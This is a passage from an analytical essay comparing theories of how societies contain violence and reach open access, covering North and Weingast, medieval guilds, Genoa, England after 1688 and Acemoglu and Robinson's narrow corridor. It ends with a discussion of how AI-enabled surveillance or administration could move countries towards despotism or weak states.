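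*Lessons*, the closing chapter of North, Wallis and colleagues (2012), offers a partial answer by distinguishing development within a limited access order, such as growth in Bangladesh, from the later move to open access. North and colleagues also recognise that closed societies differ, dividing them into fragile, basic and mature orders. But two societies of the same type could hand out equally large rents, one to generals for staying in their barracks and the other to exporters for meeting sales targets. The second would probably grow faster, and the three types do not predict which a country will choose. The rent in Bangladesh also came from foreign trade rules, so the government did not have to keep other Bangladeshis out of the business.

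### Towns and guilds before the doorstep

North and colleagues assume that elites normally set up the lasting organisations in a limited access order, and that these organisations need the state's support. Van Bavel and colleagues dispute both assumptions. Ordinary merchants, craftsmen and peasants founded thousands of medieval guilds, town communities and village associations. The archives of these organisations record huge numbers of disputes that members settled through officials of the organisation or the town, mostly without the state.

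Some of these organisations also became perpetual. From the thirteenth century, towns in the Low Countries sold perpetual annuities, which paid the buyer a yearly sum for ever. Buyers must have expected the town to honour its debts long after its leaders had died. Medieval kings still had trouble making such promises credible, so the towns' annuities count against the idea that a state must become perpetual before it can support other perpetual organisations.

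Ordinary producers sometimes organised force too. At the Battle of the Golden Spurs in 1302, militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated a French royal army that included 2,500 knights. The victory strengthened the guilds and made the towns more independent.

Van Bavel and colleagues say that the 2009 book overlooks this history because it focuses on England. The book has only one sentence on guilds, and its only detailed example of a town is Lille in the eighteenth century, long after Europe's towns were most independent. Economic growth in the Middle Ages was strongest in Italy and later in the Low Countries, where these organisations were also strongest. Both regions were also centres of long-distance trade, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the organisations.

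Weingast (2017) offers a possible reply in *Adam Smith's Theory of Violence and the Political Economics of Development*. In Smith's account, towns escaped the violence of feudal lords by bargaining with the king. The king gave them the right to govern and defend themselves, and they gave him taxes and soldiers against the lords, their common enemy. In this account, the towns did have an elite ally, the king. But Weingast explains Smith's history without claiming that it is accurate, and van Bavel and colleagues say that an overlord's recognition of a town was often only nominal.

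A better defence is that guilds were not open. They protected their members against outsiders as well as lords, and some towns, such as Florence, used force to exploit the surrounding countryside. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, most of these organisations lost their independence. Kings could afford much larger armies, and many town leaders joined the ruling elite. Van Bavel and colleagues still seem right that lasting organisations arose earlier and more often from below than the theory allows. This does not change when open access began, and they accept much of North and colleagues' account of how England reached it.

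### Open to whom?

North and colleagues date open access in Britain and the United States to 1850 and in France to 1880. But the US census of 1850 counted 3.2 million enslaved people, about a seventh of the population, who had no right to form organisations or make contracts. In 1881, France introduced a code in Algeria that let officials punish Muslim subjects for acts that were not crimes for French citizens. In Kenya in the 1950s, Britain hanged more than a thousand people during its campaign against the Mau Mau rebellion.

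One could reply that the theory defines open access by the rights of citizens, and that these governments ruled their empires as limited access orders. This fits the definition but narrows the claim. Venetian nobles also lived under impersonal rules while excluding most of the city. A theory of how societies contain violence should explain why rules that protected people in London did not protect people in Nairobi under the same government.

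Empire may also have made it easier to open access among citizens at home, by giving rival groups income and land from colonies to share. The theory barely covers this possibility because, as van Bavel and colleagues point out, it largely leaves out dealings between societies. Gray makes a related objection that it omits how the control of violence affects people's rights and freedom.

### Can the theory be wrong?

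Van Bavel and colleagues note that the 2009 book deliberately offers no testable hypotheses, and think this may be one reason it had little influence on actual research. Several reviewers, including Bates, found it hard to tell what problems and choices the people in the theory faced.

Later work partly answers the complaint. The claim about complex economies and coups could have proved false, and North once made a successful forecast. On the podcast, Weingast recalls presenting the book at the World Bank shortly before Kenya's election of December 2007. Someone in the audience called Kenya an open access order because it had competitive markets and people could form organisations. North answered that it would not last, and the violence after the election soon proved him right. But Weingast told this story years later, and North's forecast was easier to get right because it gave no date.

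The way the book classifies countries is a more serious problem. It treats Germany before Hitler as a mature limited access order, although the Weimar Republic had universal suffrage, competing parties and thousands of independent associations. If Weimar had been an open access order, its collapse after fourteen years would be strong evidence that such orders can fail. There are good reasons to exclude it, since the army never fully accepted civilian control and judges often treated right-wing violence leniently. But a historian needs to apply the same tests to Britain and France without relying on knowledge of what happened to them later.

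### Can open access orders slide back?

The theory implies that open access orders are hard to reverse, because independent firms, parties and associations can resist a government that tries to restrict access. The record to the end of the twentieth century was encouraging. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

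Hungary had passed that income level by 2010, when the Fidesz party won about 53 percent of the vote and two thirds of the seats in parliament. Fidesz wrote a new constitution without opposition votes and filled the Constitutional Court with judges it chose. In 2018, the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets gave them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from review by the competition authority. In 2020, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates democracies, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy.

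Hungary under Fidesz fits the double balance, since a party that controlled politics used its power to limit competition in business. It fits less well with the idea that independent organisations will defend open access, because Hungary had many of them and they did not stop Fidesz. A defender of the theory could say that Hungary had never become fully open, but this raises the classification problem again.

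Older democracies have faced tests too. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat, whereas Al Gore had accepted the Supreme Court's ruling against him in 2000. But the courts had rejected Trump's challenges, and Joe Biden took office on time. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours.

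Researchers disagree about how widespread the decline is. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little worldwide change over the previous decade. Experts who rate democracies may have become more pessimistic. Others reply that a modern leader can weaken courts and newspapers while still holding elections, which counts of election results may miss. The evidence seems enough to show that wealth and competitive elections do not make a country safe. It is less clear that a long-established open access order has ever fully closed from within.

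### How many countries support each claim?

The theory's claims about limited access orders have the widest support. Data on hundreds of regimes show that violent changes of power are common in poor countries, and centuries of data link prosperity to fewer and milder economic declines. The claim that rents keep the peace rests more on case studies, because researchers can count coups much more easily than they can determine what rents each armed group receives and what it would do without them.

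The account of how a society opens has the least support. It relies mainly on Britain, the United States and France, which are not independent cases. The United States inherited English law, and France competed with Britain for centuries. All three had Atlantic trade and gained land or income by conquest. Later examples such as Chile, South Korea and Taiwan widen the evidence, but they could copy institutions that already existed elsewhere. Weingast says on the podcast that rich countries developed without really knowing how they did it.

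Countries that came close to open access and then turned back could help separate causes from coincidences. Erik Grimmer-Solem (2015) describes Imperial Germany as a mature limited access order at the doorstep of open access. It had large corporations, respected courts and an elected parliament, but its army answered to the emperor.

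## Does open access depend on rough equality among elites or on concentrated force?

The German emperor's control of the army points to a difficulty in the theory. Limited access orders rest on several armed factions that can threaten one another, but the third doorstep condition requires all armed forces to be under one organisation. In their 2006 paper, North and colleagues call this "extremely unlikely" in a limited access order, and they think neither Britain nor France had political control of its military until sometime in the eighteenth century.

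Scholars disagree about what leads to open access. According to the *parity thesis*, common rules appear when no faction can safely override the others. According to the *concentration thesis*, they can appear only after somebody has disarmed the factions.

### Stalemate and shared power

People who overthrow a dictator can usually replace him. Olson argues that some have not done so because none of them was strong enough. In a few places, historical accidents spread force and resources so widely that no leader could defeat all the others. The leaders could keep fighting without result or share power. Once they shared it, each wanted courts that no rival controlled. They could also accept elections, because the others would ally against any group that seemed likely to win every time.

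Olson acknowledges that a stalemate can also produce several small dictatorships if each leader can rule a region of his own. He therefore expects power sharing mainly where the rival groups live mixed together, or where a small state could not defend itself. His examples are England in 1689 and the thirteen American colonies, which differed over slavery and religion and could not control one another.

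The political scientist Francis Fukuyama looks at a different balance, between the state and organised elites, in *The Origins of Political Order* (2011). Hungary's nobles were strong enough to deny their king taxes and soldiers, and in 1526 the Ottomans destroyed his army at Mohács. Russia's nobles were too weak and divided to resist the tsar. England had both a strong crown and a Parliament whose members could act together, and Fukuyama thinks this is why its government became accountable.

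In *Political Order and Inequality* (2015), Carles Boix traces equality of power partly to the technology of war. A few rich fighters could dominate everyone else where victory depended on warhorses and armour, but farmers and townspeople could defend themselves where cheap infantry weapons worked well, as the Flemish militias did against French knights in 1302.

### Genoa's weak magistrate

Genoa, Venice's rival, tried to make a balance of power last. Greif's *Building a State* describes how the Genoese formed a self-governing commune under elected consuls shortly after 1096. Two especially powerful clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, each kept enough soldiers to deter the other.

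This peace held back trade. Foreign rulers gave Genoese merchants privileges, such as lower customs duties, in return for naval support or a promise not to attack. The city won many privileges only when both clans contributed forces. But each new privilege made control of Genoa more valuable, so the clans had a reason to limit how many they won. In the 1150s, the clans cooperated because they feared the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa. When that danger receded in 1164, control of the city was worth more than before, and the clans went to war with each other.

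The fighting continued on and off for thirty years. In 1194, an agent of the next emperor proposed that an outsider called a *podestà* govern the city, and both clans accepted. The Genoese soon began to choose their own podestà, usually for a year. He brought soldiers and judges, but he was weaker than either clan.

Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has a strength of 3. Under the contest function with m set at 4, a clan that attacks the other has an even chance of winning if the podestà stays out. If he helps the defender, the attacker's chance falls to 26 percent. The podestà is too weak to seize the city himself, and he has little reason to take a bribe from the attacker, because a victorious clan could refuse to pay him. But the arrangement needs clans of roughly equal strength, because if the defender's strength fell to 6, the attacker would have a 60 percent chance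 of winning even if the podestà helped the defender.

Genoa paid its podestà well and kept him apart from local society. He could not marry, buy property or do business there. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave the city for several years. Long-distance trade grew by at least 6 percent a year between 1191 and 1214. By 1314, it was more than forty-six times as large as in 1160.

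The system broke down in 1339. It had deterred the clans from fighting but had given them no reason to disarm. They fortified their houses, built networks of supporters and taught their members to take revenge. Families outside the old clans grew rich from trade and formed their own armed factions. Over the next two hundred years, Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars. Parity among the clans had supported common rules for almost a century and a half, but it had not brought the city closer to putting its armed forces under one authority.

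### Order before liberty

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that equality leads to conflict. He thought people were nearly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others. They can therefore all hope to get what they want, and they fight when they want the same thing. Hobbes concluded that they would be safe only under a power strong enough to frighten them all into keeping their agreements.

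Tilly gave a historical version of the argument in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). European rulers disarmed their rivals at home while fighting enemies abroad. The Tudors reduced the private armies of English lords, and in the 1620s Cardinal Richelieu began destroying castles inside France. But wars were expensive, so rulers had to bargain with the people who could pay for them. In Tilly's account, these bargains produced some of the rights that subjects later enjoyed.

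The American political scientist Samuel Huntington applied similar reasoning to new states in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He wrote that authority "has to exist before it can be limited" and worried that elections would bring disorder to countries whose governments could barely govern.

South Korea and Taiwan seem to support him. General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, and his government controlled the banks and directed credit to exporters. After Park was assassinated in 1979, another general, Chun Doo-hwan, seized control. Huge protests in June 1987 made Chun's government accept direct presidential elections. The opposition split its vote, and Roh Tae-woo, a former general and Chun's ally, won with about 37 percent.

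Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987, and its ruling party, the Kuomintang, controlled the army. The party allowed an election for the whole legislature in 1992 and a direct presidential election in 1996, and it did not lose the presidency until 2000. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that strong ruling parties can accept democracy because they expect to keep winning for some time. This reverses the parity thesis, since the rulers opened politics while they were still ahead.

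The two cases do not show that concentrated force is enough. North Korea's rulers have had at least as firm a hold on their army since the 1950s, and they have not opened access. The South Korean army had overthrown the government twice. President Kim Young-sam secured civilian control of it only in 1993, six years after the 1987 elections, by removing a secret faction of officers. In South Korea, political competition therefore came before full control of the military, whereas the doorstep account puts control first.

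### England after 1688

Both sides can cite England as evidence. Olson points out that the civil wars of the 1640s had produced no lasting winner, and that none of the groups that removed James II in 1688 could rule alone. A supporter of the concentration thesis could answer that the Tudors had already disarmed most of the nobles.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) became the standard account of the settlement. The Stuart kings were short of money and raised it in many ways, including selling monopolies and titles. The sale of titles doubled the number of lay peers, which reduced the weight of each existing lord's vote. In 1640, the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. The king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

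After 1688, the king could not raise new taxes without Parliament or dismiss judges at will. According to North and Weingast, two things made these limits self-enforcing. Parliament had already dethroned two kings, so its threat to remove another was credible. It also agreed to fund the government properly, which let William III fight a major war against France. Parliament could not easily abuse its new power, because only the Crown could propose spending and independent courts protected property.

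The threat of removal did not rest on a parliamentary army, since Parliament had none in 1688 and could not credibly threaten to create one (Greif and Rubin, 2023, *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*). North and Weingast think the rebels of the 1640s would probably have failed if Charles I had had a standing army. James II did have one, but William brought a Dutch army, and several of James's leading officers deserted to William.

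Greif and Rubin instead trace Parliament's authority to the Tudors, who had weak hereditary claims to the throne. After the break with the pope, these monarchs asked Parliament to endorse important decisions, including who would succeed them, and people came to believe that a law needed Parliament's authority. That belief helps explain why James's opponents turned to Parliament, but it would probably not have removed him without William's soldiers. Hough and Grier, in *England*, also give force a role, stressing an alliance between merchants and the navy that had grown since 1600.

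Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but find few new rules in the settlement. A fourteenth-century law already required a parliament every year, and Parliament had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The revolution gave Parliament more power to enforce such rules. From 1689 it met every year, and its sessions lasted almost twice as long as before. William wanted the customs revenue for life, as James had received it, but Parliament gave it to him for four years. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that other constitutional reforms did matter, even though some had precedents.

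Pincus and Robinson argue that the change also depended on the Whigs, a party with strong support among merchants and manufacturers. The Whigs were willing to pay for William's war because they feared French control of trade, and they largely directed policy in the following decades. This fits poorly with the parity thesis, since one party had the upper hand. Pincus and Robinson also count six failed rebellions between 1692 and 1722, as well as a civil war in 1715. But the party out of power could still hurt the one in office. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis.

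The war greatly enlarged England's forces, which averaged more than 115,000 men, and military spending took about 74 percent of the state's budget. William commanded these forces, but Parliament paid for them. Under the Declaration of Rights of 1689, a peacetime army was also illegal without Parliament's consent. After the war, Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men and made William send his Dutch guards home, over his bitter objections. Neither a balance of arms nor a monopoly of them explains well why a king with an experienced army gave way to an assembly with none.

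### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

An assembly can punish a king only if enough of its members act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this as a coordination problem. In the model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can survive resistance from either one alone, but not from both together.

Suppose two groups each earn 10 a year and the ruler can seize 4 from one of them. Resisting costs a group 1. If the victim expects no help, it will submit, because it keeps 6 by submitting and only 5 by resisting alone. If the other group also resists, the victim keeps 9.

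The other group, however, has to pay 1 to protect somebody else's money. It may do so if it expects the ruler to rob it later. If the ruler would otherwise take 4 from one group at random each year, each group can expect to lose 2 a year. If money due next year is again worth 90 percent of money today, the losses from next year onwards are worth 18 now, so the group gains by paying 1 to prevent them. But the ruler can rob the same group every year and give the other group 1 of the 4 he takes. The favoured group then does better to stay out, the victim submits, and the ruler keeps 3 a year.

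James II lost the support of the Tories, the group the Crown had favoured. In the early 1680s, the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to exclude the Whigs, its main opponents, and the Tories mostly accepted this. Those towns elected 104 members of Parliament in the mid-1680s, only one of them a Whig. Between 1686 and 1688, James turned on the Tories too, and the two parties joined to remove him.

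Weingast's model suggests an answer to Pincus and Robinson's point that the settlement contained little new law. The two parties needed a list of acts that both would resist, whoever the victim was. Old rules could do this as well as new ones, provided each party expected the other to act on them. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) gives some support to this reading. Koyama used data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to study how elite coalitions formed and broke apart over the disputes behind the century's crises, such as religion. He concludes that the main achievement of the Revolution and the settlement after 1702 was a solid coalition of elites whose views on those disputes were relatively settled.

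A ruler may benefit from letting his supporters combine against him. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) considers a leader who needs captains to fight for him and promises to reward them after victory. Once he wins, he will be tempted to cheat them one at a time. If the captains meet regularly in a court or council, they will hear when he cheats one of them, and they can all desert him. This gives them more reason to believe his promises, so he can recruit better support than a rival whom nobody can punish.

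Elites also need protection from one another. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, argues that they have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline members who defy the group. A state that is too weak would fail to discipline them, as happened in Genoa.

The groups in Weingast's model can be weaker than the ruler, but they must depend on each other. If the Tories could have removed James alone, they would have had less reason to protect the Whigs. The model therefore still requires a limited kind of parity, in which no group can be sure of its safety without help from the rest.

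### Arms, money and organisation

The two theses are easier to reconcile if we separate control of arms from control of money and organisations. In the table, a resource is "concentrated" if one authority or a few armed lords control nearly all of it. Arms are "dispersed" if several rival forces hold them, and money and organisations are "dispersed" if they belong to many people who do not command the army.

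| | Money and organisation concentrated | Money and organisation dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms concentrated** | Soviet Union: the ruling party controlled the army, almost all businesses and the courts, so nobody outside it could punish it | England after 1688: the king commanded the army, but Parliament and private lenders could withhold its pay |
| **Arms dispersed** | Feudal Europe: the great lords held both the land and the soldiers, and often fought one another | Genoa under the podestà: many families grew rich from trade, but the clans kept their own forces |

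In Adam Smith's account of feudal Europe, as Weingast explains it, better land supported more soldiers, and towns became independent only when they could defeat the lords locally. The people who produced wealth therefore needed arms of their own first, because an armed lord could have taken the money that an unarmed town tried to withhold.

The table suggests that open access depends on several groups having the power to punish, and that spreading arms among them is one way to provide it. Arms may be the only effective way while lords can plunder at will, but once an army depends on taxes and loans, the threat to withhold money can replace them. On this view, both theses are partly right. Somebody has to bring the private armies under one command, as Hobbes and Huntington thought, but other organised groups must still be able to punish the commander for breaking the rules.

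South Korea fits reasonably well. By 1987, it had large private companies, churches, student groups and a growing middle class. Chun could have sent in the army, but he would have risked the 1988 Seoul Olympics and his alliance with the United States, which warned him against it. Some of the power to punish him came from abroad. Taiwan's ruling party owned many large businesses, but small private firms produced most of the country's exports.

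Genoa's later history also shows how people with money could protect themselves when many groups held arms. After Venice defeated the city in 1381, Genoa could not repay its debts and handed control of several taxes to its creditors. They organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio, which eventually governed most of the towns in Genoa's territory. Whoever won power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights. But Greif quotes Machiavelli's remark that the bank had "arms, money, and influence", so it did not rely on financial pressure alone.

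The United States is a harder case. North and colleagues date its open access order to 1850, yet its federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860, and the states had their own militias. By their definition, a society in civil war fails the third doorstep condition, consolidated control of the military, so the United States failed it in 1861. Either open access can exist for a time without that control, or North and colleagues date it too early. Olson's warning about regional power fits this case better. The slave states occupied a continuous territory, so their leaders could try to set up a separate government instead of sharing power after losing an election.

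The reconciliation would explain nothing if we inferred who could punish a ruler only from what happened to him. Chile had strong parties, unions and business associations in 1973, but they disagreed about who had broken the rules, and many supported the coup. Weingast's model can explain the coup as a failure to agree, but unless researchers measure agreement beforehand, it can explain any outcome in the same way.

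An army's sources of money are easier to measure. If the reconciliation is right, an army that needs taxes voted by others should be less likely to seize power than one with its own mines, businesses or foreign funding. Egypt's army, which owns factories and receives about $1.3 billion a year in American aid, removed an elected president in 2013. One case proves little, but a study could record where many armies got their money before any crisis began. If, after allowing for income and earlier coups, coups were equally common whatever the source of money, the argument would be much weaker. A country that opened lastingly while one ruler still controlled its army, economy and associations would be more direct evidence against it.

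Even a well-supported version of the argument that open access depends on rough equality among elites would not explain why rules come to protect people who cannot enforce them. Like Venice's commoners, most English people had no vote after 1688, and the Parliament that restrained the king passed laws allowing landowners to enclose the common land that poorer villagers used.

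## Is liberty a balance between state and society?

Poorer English villagers could not make Parliament protect them after 1688. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that ordinary people become free only when they can organise well enough to control those who run the state, and when the state is strong enough to protect them from one another.

Acemoglu and Robinson take their idea of liberty from the philosopher John Locke. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* describes it as living free from violence and intimidation, and being able to make choices about one's life without fear of unreasonable punishment or harsh social sanctions. Both governments and neighbours can take this liberty away.

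### Three Leviathans

Hobbes named the state after Leviathan, a biblical sea monster. Acemoglu and Robinson describe three main kinds of Leviathan. A *Despotic Leviathan* is stronger than society and gives people no say in how it uses its power. Their main example is China since the Qin dynasty united it in 221 BCE. Under an *Absent Leviathan*, the state is weak or missing, and clans or other traditional groups keep order through custom. Custom can prevent much violence, but it may also determine whom people marry and what work they do, so Acemoglu and Robinson call it a "cage of norms".

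A *Shackled Leviathan* is a strong state that an organised society can control. Acemoglu and Robinson think liberty lasts only under such a state, in a *narrow corridor* between the other two kinds of state. Some countries have the faults of both. In *State-in-Society 2.0*, a review of the book and two others, Wang points to its "Paper Leviathans", such as Argentina and Colombia, where the state is disorganised and almost absent outside the main cities but still answers to nobody.

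To stay in the corridor, state and society must both keep growing stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When a government starts to tax the whole country, for example, people have a reason to form a national movement, which may demand courts or schools that only a more capable government can provide. Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from people mobilising in this way and not from "clever institutional design". This view is closer to Weingast's than it sounds, since an agreed rule can help people recognise when to mobilise.

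### How the contest works

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the argument into a formal model. An elite controls the state's capacity, s, and society has a capacity of its own, x. Both range from 0 to 1. Capacity wears out at a steady rate, δ, so each side has to keep investing:

change in s = elite's investment − δ

change in x = society's investment − δ

The two sides then fight over the whole of national income. The elite wins if

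s ≥ x + luck

Luck is usually small and equally likely to favour either side, so the elite's chance of winning depends on its lead, s − x.

Building capacity is more expensive below a threshold, γ. Before Britain could collect much excise tax, for instance, it had to train, pay and supervise officers all over the country, but after that it could add new taxes cheaply. Protesters likewise need associations before they can campaign nationally. Each side invests until a little more capacity is worth exactly what it costs:

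h(s − x) = c′(i) + max(γ − own capacity, 0)

Here h is how much a little more capacity raises a side's chance of winning, and c′(i) is the ordinary cost of adding it. The last term is the extra cost below the threshold. h is greatest when the sides are evenly matched, because a little more strength rarely changes the result of a one-sided fight. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this about h, but show that contest functions based on the ratio of two strengths have much the same property.

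Suppose that extra capacity is worth 1 minus the gap between state and society, and that replacing what wears out costs 0.5. A side below a threshold of 0.45 has an added cost equal to its shortfall. If both sides start at 0.6, there is no gap, so extra capacity is worth 1 and costs 0.5, and both grow until they reach the maximum of 1. This is the inclusive state, the model's version of the Shackled Leviathan.

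If the state starts at 0.8 and society at 0.1, extra capacity is worth only 0.3 but would take society 0.85 in effort, so society stops building and its capacity falls to zero. The elite also lets its capacity decline, because 0.3 is less than the 0.5 in effort it would need. The decline stops at a capacity of 0.5, where the elite wins about 88 percent of contests and has no reason to build more. The despotic state therefore ends up with half the capacity of the inclusive one. Reversing the starting positions produces the weak state, with society at 0.5 and the state at zero. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, a working-paper version, suggests that society might start out ahead because its customs already limit political hierarchy.

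A war or a new technology that strengthens the state can then have opposite effects in different countries. The table shows the effect of a sudden rise of 0.3 in the state's capacity, using the same numbers.

| Society's capacity | State's capacity | Outcome without the rise | State's capacity after the rise | Outcome after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Weak state | 0.4 | Inclusive state |
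| 0.3 | 0.4 | Inclusive state | 0.7 | Despotic state |

In the first country, the state becomes strong enough for competition to be worthwhile. In the second, extra capacity is now worth 0.6 to society but costs 0.65, so society gives up. The state gains at first but eventually falls back to 0.5, whereas it would otherwise have reached 1.

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that the three outcomes are stable under their assumptions, one of which is that each generation thinks only of its own contest. If both sides care enough about the future, only the balanced outcome remains. They consider impatience realistic because elite families die out or lose power in wars, but it seems less realistic for a ruling party that plans decades ahead.

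The proof is about capacity, not liberty. In the balanced outcome, each side wins half the time and the winner still takes everything. The claim that such a contest makes people free rests on the history in the book, and some of that history fits the model poorly. Wang reports that Acemoglu and Robinson say Weimar Germany left the corridor because each side was trying to destroy the other. Landowners were especially afraid of democracy because a government can seize land more easily than a professional's skills. Close competition can therefore end in despotism if people have too much to lose, as Weingast argued about Chile.

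### Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with early modern Europe. Brandenburg-Prussia and Switzerland had inherited many of the same institutions from the Holy Roman Empire. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous herding countries with clans. Acemoglu and Robinson trace the countries' different paths mainly to how strong each state was at the start.

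Frederick William became ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia in 1640, during the Thirty Years' War. He needed money for an army, and assemblies called Estates had to approve his taxes. In 1653 he obtained 530,000 thalers over six years in return for exempting nobles from tax. His own officials collected the money, which allowed him to start building a bureaucracy. Soon he was taxing without the Estates' consent. He took away their militias and had leading opponents arrested, and by 1659 the Estates had withdrawn to local matters.

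The Swiss cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore in 1291 to defend one another and to accept no judge who had bought his office or came from outside. They defeated a Habsburg army at Morgarten in 1315, and other cantons later joined them. After 1415, delegates from all the cantons met regularly.

In Montenegro, a bishop ruled but could not force the clans to do anything. Two clans revolted when Bishop Njegoš tried to create a state in the 1840s. His nephew Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and three clans declared independence. A member of one of those clans assassinated Danilo in 1860.

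War affected the three countries differently, as the model allows. The Habsburg threat led the cantons to cooperate without giving any ruler control over them, whereas the Thirty Years' War helped Frederick William override the Estates. The Montenegrins fought the Ottomans continually, but the fighting never led the clans to accept a central government.

Most surprisingly, the model implies that Switzerland should have ended up with a more capable state than Prussia. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes took about 10 percent of national income in Switzerland and 5 percent in Prussia. But the Swiss figure is largely guesswork. Central government taxes came to only 1.8 percent, and they have no figures for what the cantons collected at the time. They infer that the cantons collected a lot, partly from the fact that local income taxes were more than eleven times as large as federal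 ones in 1965. Prussia had also had an elected parliament for over ten years by 1860, so it was no longer a clear case of despotism.

Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that the three countries differed little around 1600 is also doubtful, because by then the Swiss had been fighting together for three centuries and had governed themselves in practice for one. Acemoglu and Robinson also chose the countries for their different outcomes, so the comparison can only illustrate the model, not test it.

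The model makes testable predictions. If two countries have equally strong societies and the same war strengthens both states, the country whose state was already stronger should be more likely to become despotic. Acemoglu and Robinson also predict that despotism becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, so they expect it to be very hard for China to move to an inclusive state.

### Elites as a single player

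North and colleagues start from a balance among elites and find it hard to explain why outsiders gain equal rights, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson start from a balance between elites and everyone else. In Venice, the nobles checked one another well enough to stop any doge from becoming a dictator, but the commoners were too poorly organised to keep their place in politics or the galley trade. By Acemoglu and Robinson's standard, the balance among the nobles could not make the rest of the city free.

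However, Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats elites as a single player, so it cannot explain why elites don't fight one another. The two say their theory covers the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse's finding that, after communism, states became more capable where parties competed, as in Hungary and Poland, than where one party dominated, as in Slovakia. But rival parties are led by rival elites, so this evidence fits a balance among elites at least as well as it fits a balance between state and society.

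Wang objects that state and society are often not separate rivals, since the same man may be both a royal official and the head of a clan. Wang argues instead that the strength of the state depends on how elites are connected. If they have ties to one another and to groups across the country, they want a strong central government and can unite against a ruler who abuses it. England after the Norman Conquest is one of Wang's examples. If each has ties only to his own region, as in medieval France, the ruler can divide and dominate them.

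Wang also thinks the book gives too much weight to starting conditions, for example by treating Chinese history as unbroken despotism since the Qin. Wang adds that researchers have made progress in measuring state capacity but have no reliable measure of society's capacity. Catalyst's *Book Review* says that the book does not adequately define society and that the corridor is inherently unsustainable.

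The formal paper partly addresses this. Acemoglu and Robinson define society's capacity as its ability to organise and act collectively, and they cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on what makes this possible, such as ways to monitor members and settle their disputes. Researchers could look for these things in advance. In the model, a war or other shock can also move a country off its original path. But until somebody measures society's capacity independently of liberty, researchers will be tempted to call society strong wherever liberty survived.

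### How AI could push a country out of the corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could push a free country out of the corridor, towards despotism or a state too weak to govern.

The push towards despotism would come partly from cheap surveillance. A government can regulate only what it can observe, and an AI model could watch every street camera all the time. The police could then punish every minor offence, including many that officers now sensibly ignore. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. American regulators could detect this in every car, and in 2022 Tesla had to recall the software.

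AI could also take over the work of officials, who can restrain a ruler by refusing his orders. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to be able to do most administrative work, and warn that very few people will make the decisions unless governments deliberately share control of these agents.

The opposite danger is that individuals, companies and criminals adopt AI faster than governments and use it to hide money in complicated financial structures, invent false identities, or do more than officials can track. People might then stop seeing the government as useful or legitimate, and armed groups could use AI to organise insurgencies.

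Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already described this second path in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), part of a series of essays. In the third essay, he imagines a US government that barely adapts. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so people turn to private arbitration, and tax audits collapse because AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. By the 2040s, private cities provide their own security. Some countries have become police states or monarchies, others have failed, and a third group remains open, with highly automated governments like Estonia's. Hammond calls the forecast "informed speculation".

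The essay's most concrete evidence is the rise of ride-hailing apps. In markets such as New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and private companies took over much of the control that a public commission had held over the business. But in 2018 New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. The city had caught up, as we would expect from the Red Queen effect, although a few large companies are easier to regulate than millions of people with their own AI agents.

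Bullock and colleagues give plausible reasons to fear both dangers, but no model or data to show which is greater. If Acemoglu and Robinson's model is right, that depends on the country. AI that helps officials collect taxes might bring a country into the corridor if its government cannot control its clans, but might eliminate the remaining opposition if the government is already dominant.

AI could also make it easier for people to organise. The second country in the table became despotic because society's capacity, at 0.3, was below the threshold of 0.45, which made it harder to build more. If AI tools lowered society's threshold to 0.2, extra capacity would be worth 0.6 and take only 0.5 in effort to build, so society would keep building and the country would stay in the corridor. This assumes that organised people can still threaten the elite, which they would be less able to do if machines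 had replaced most workers.

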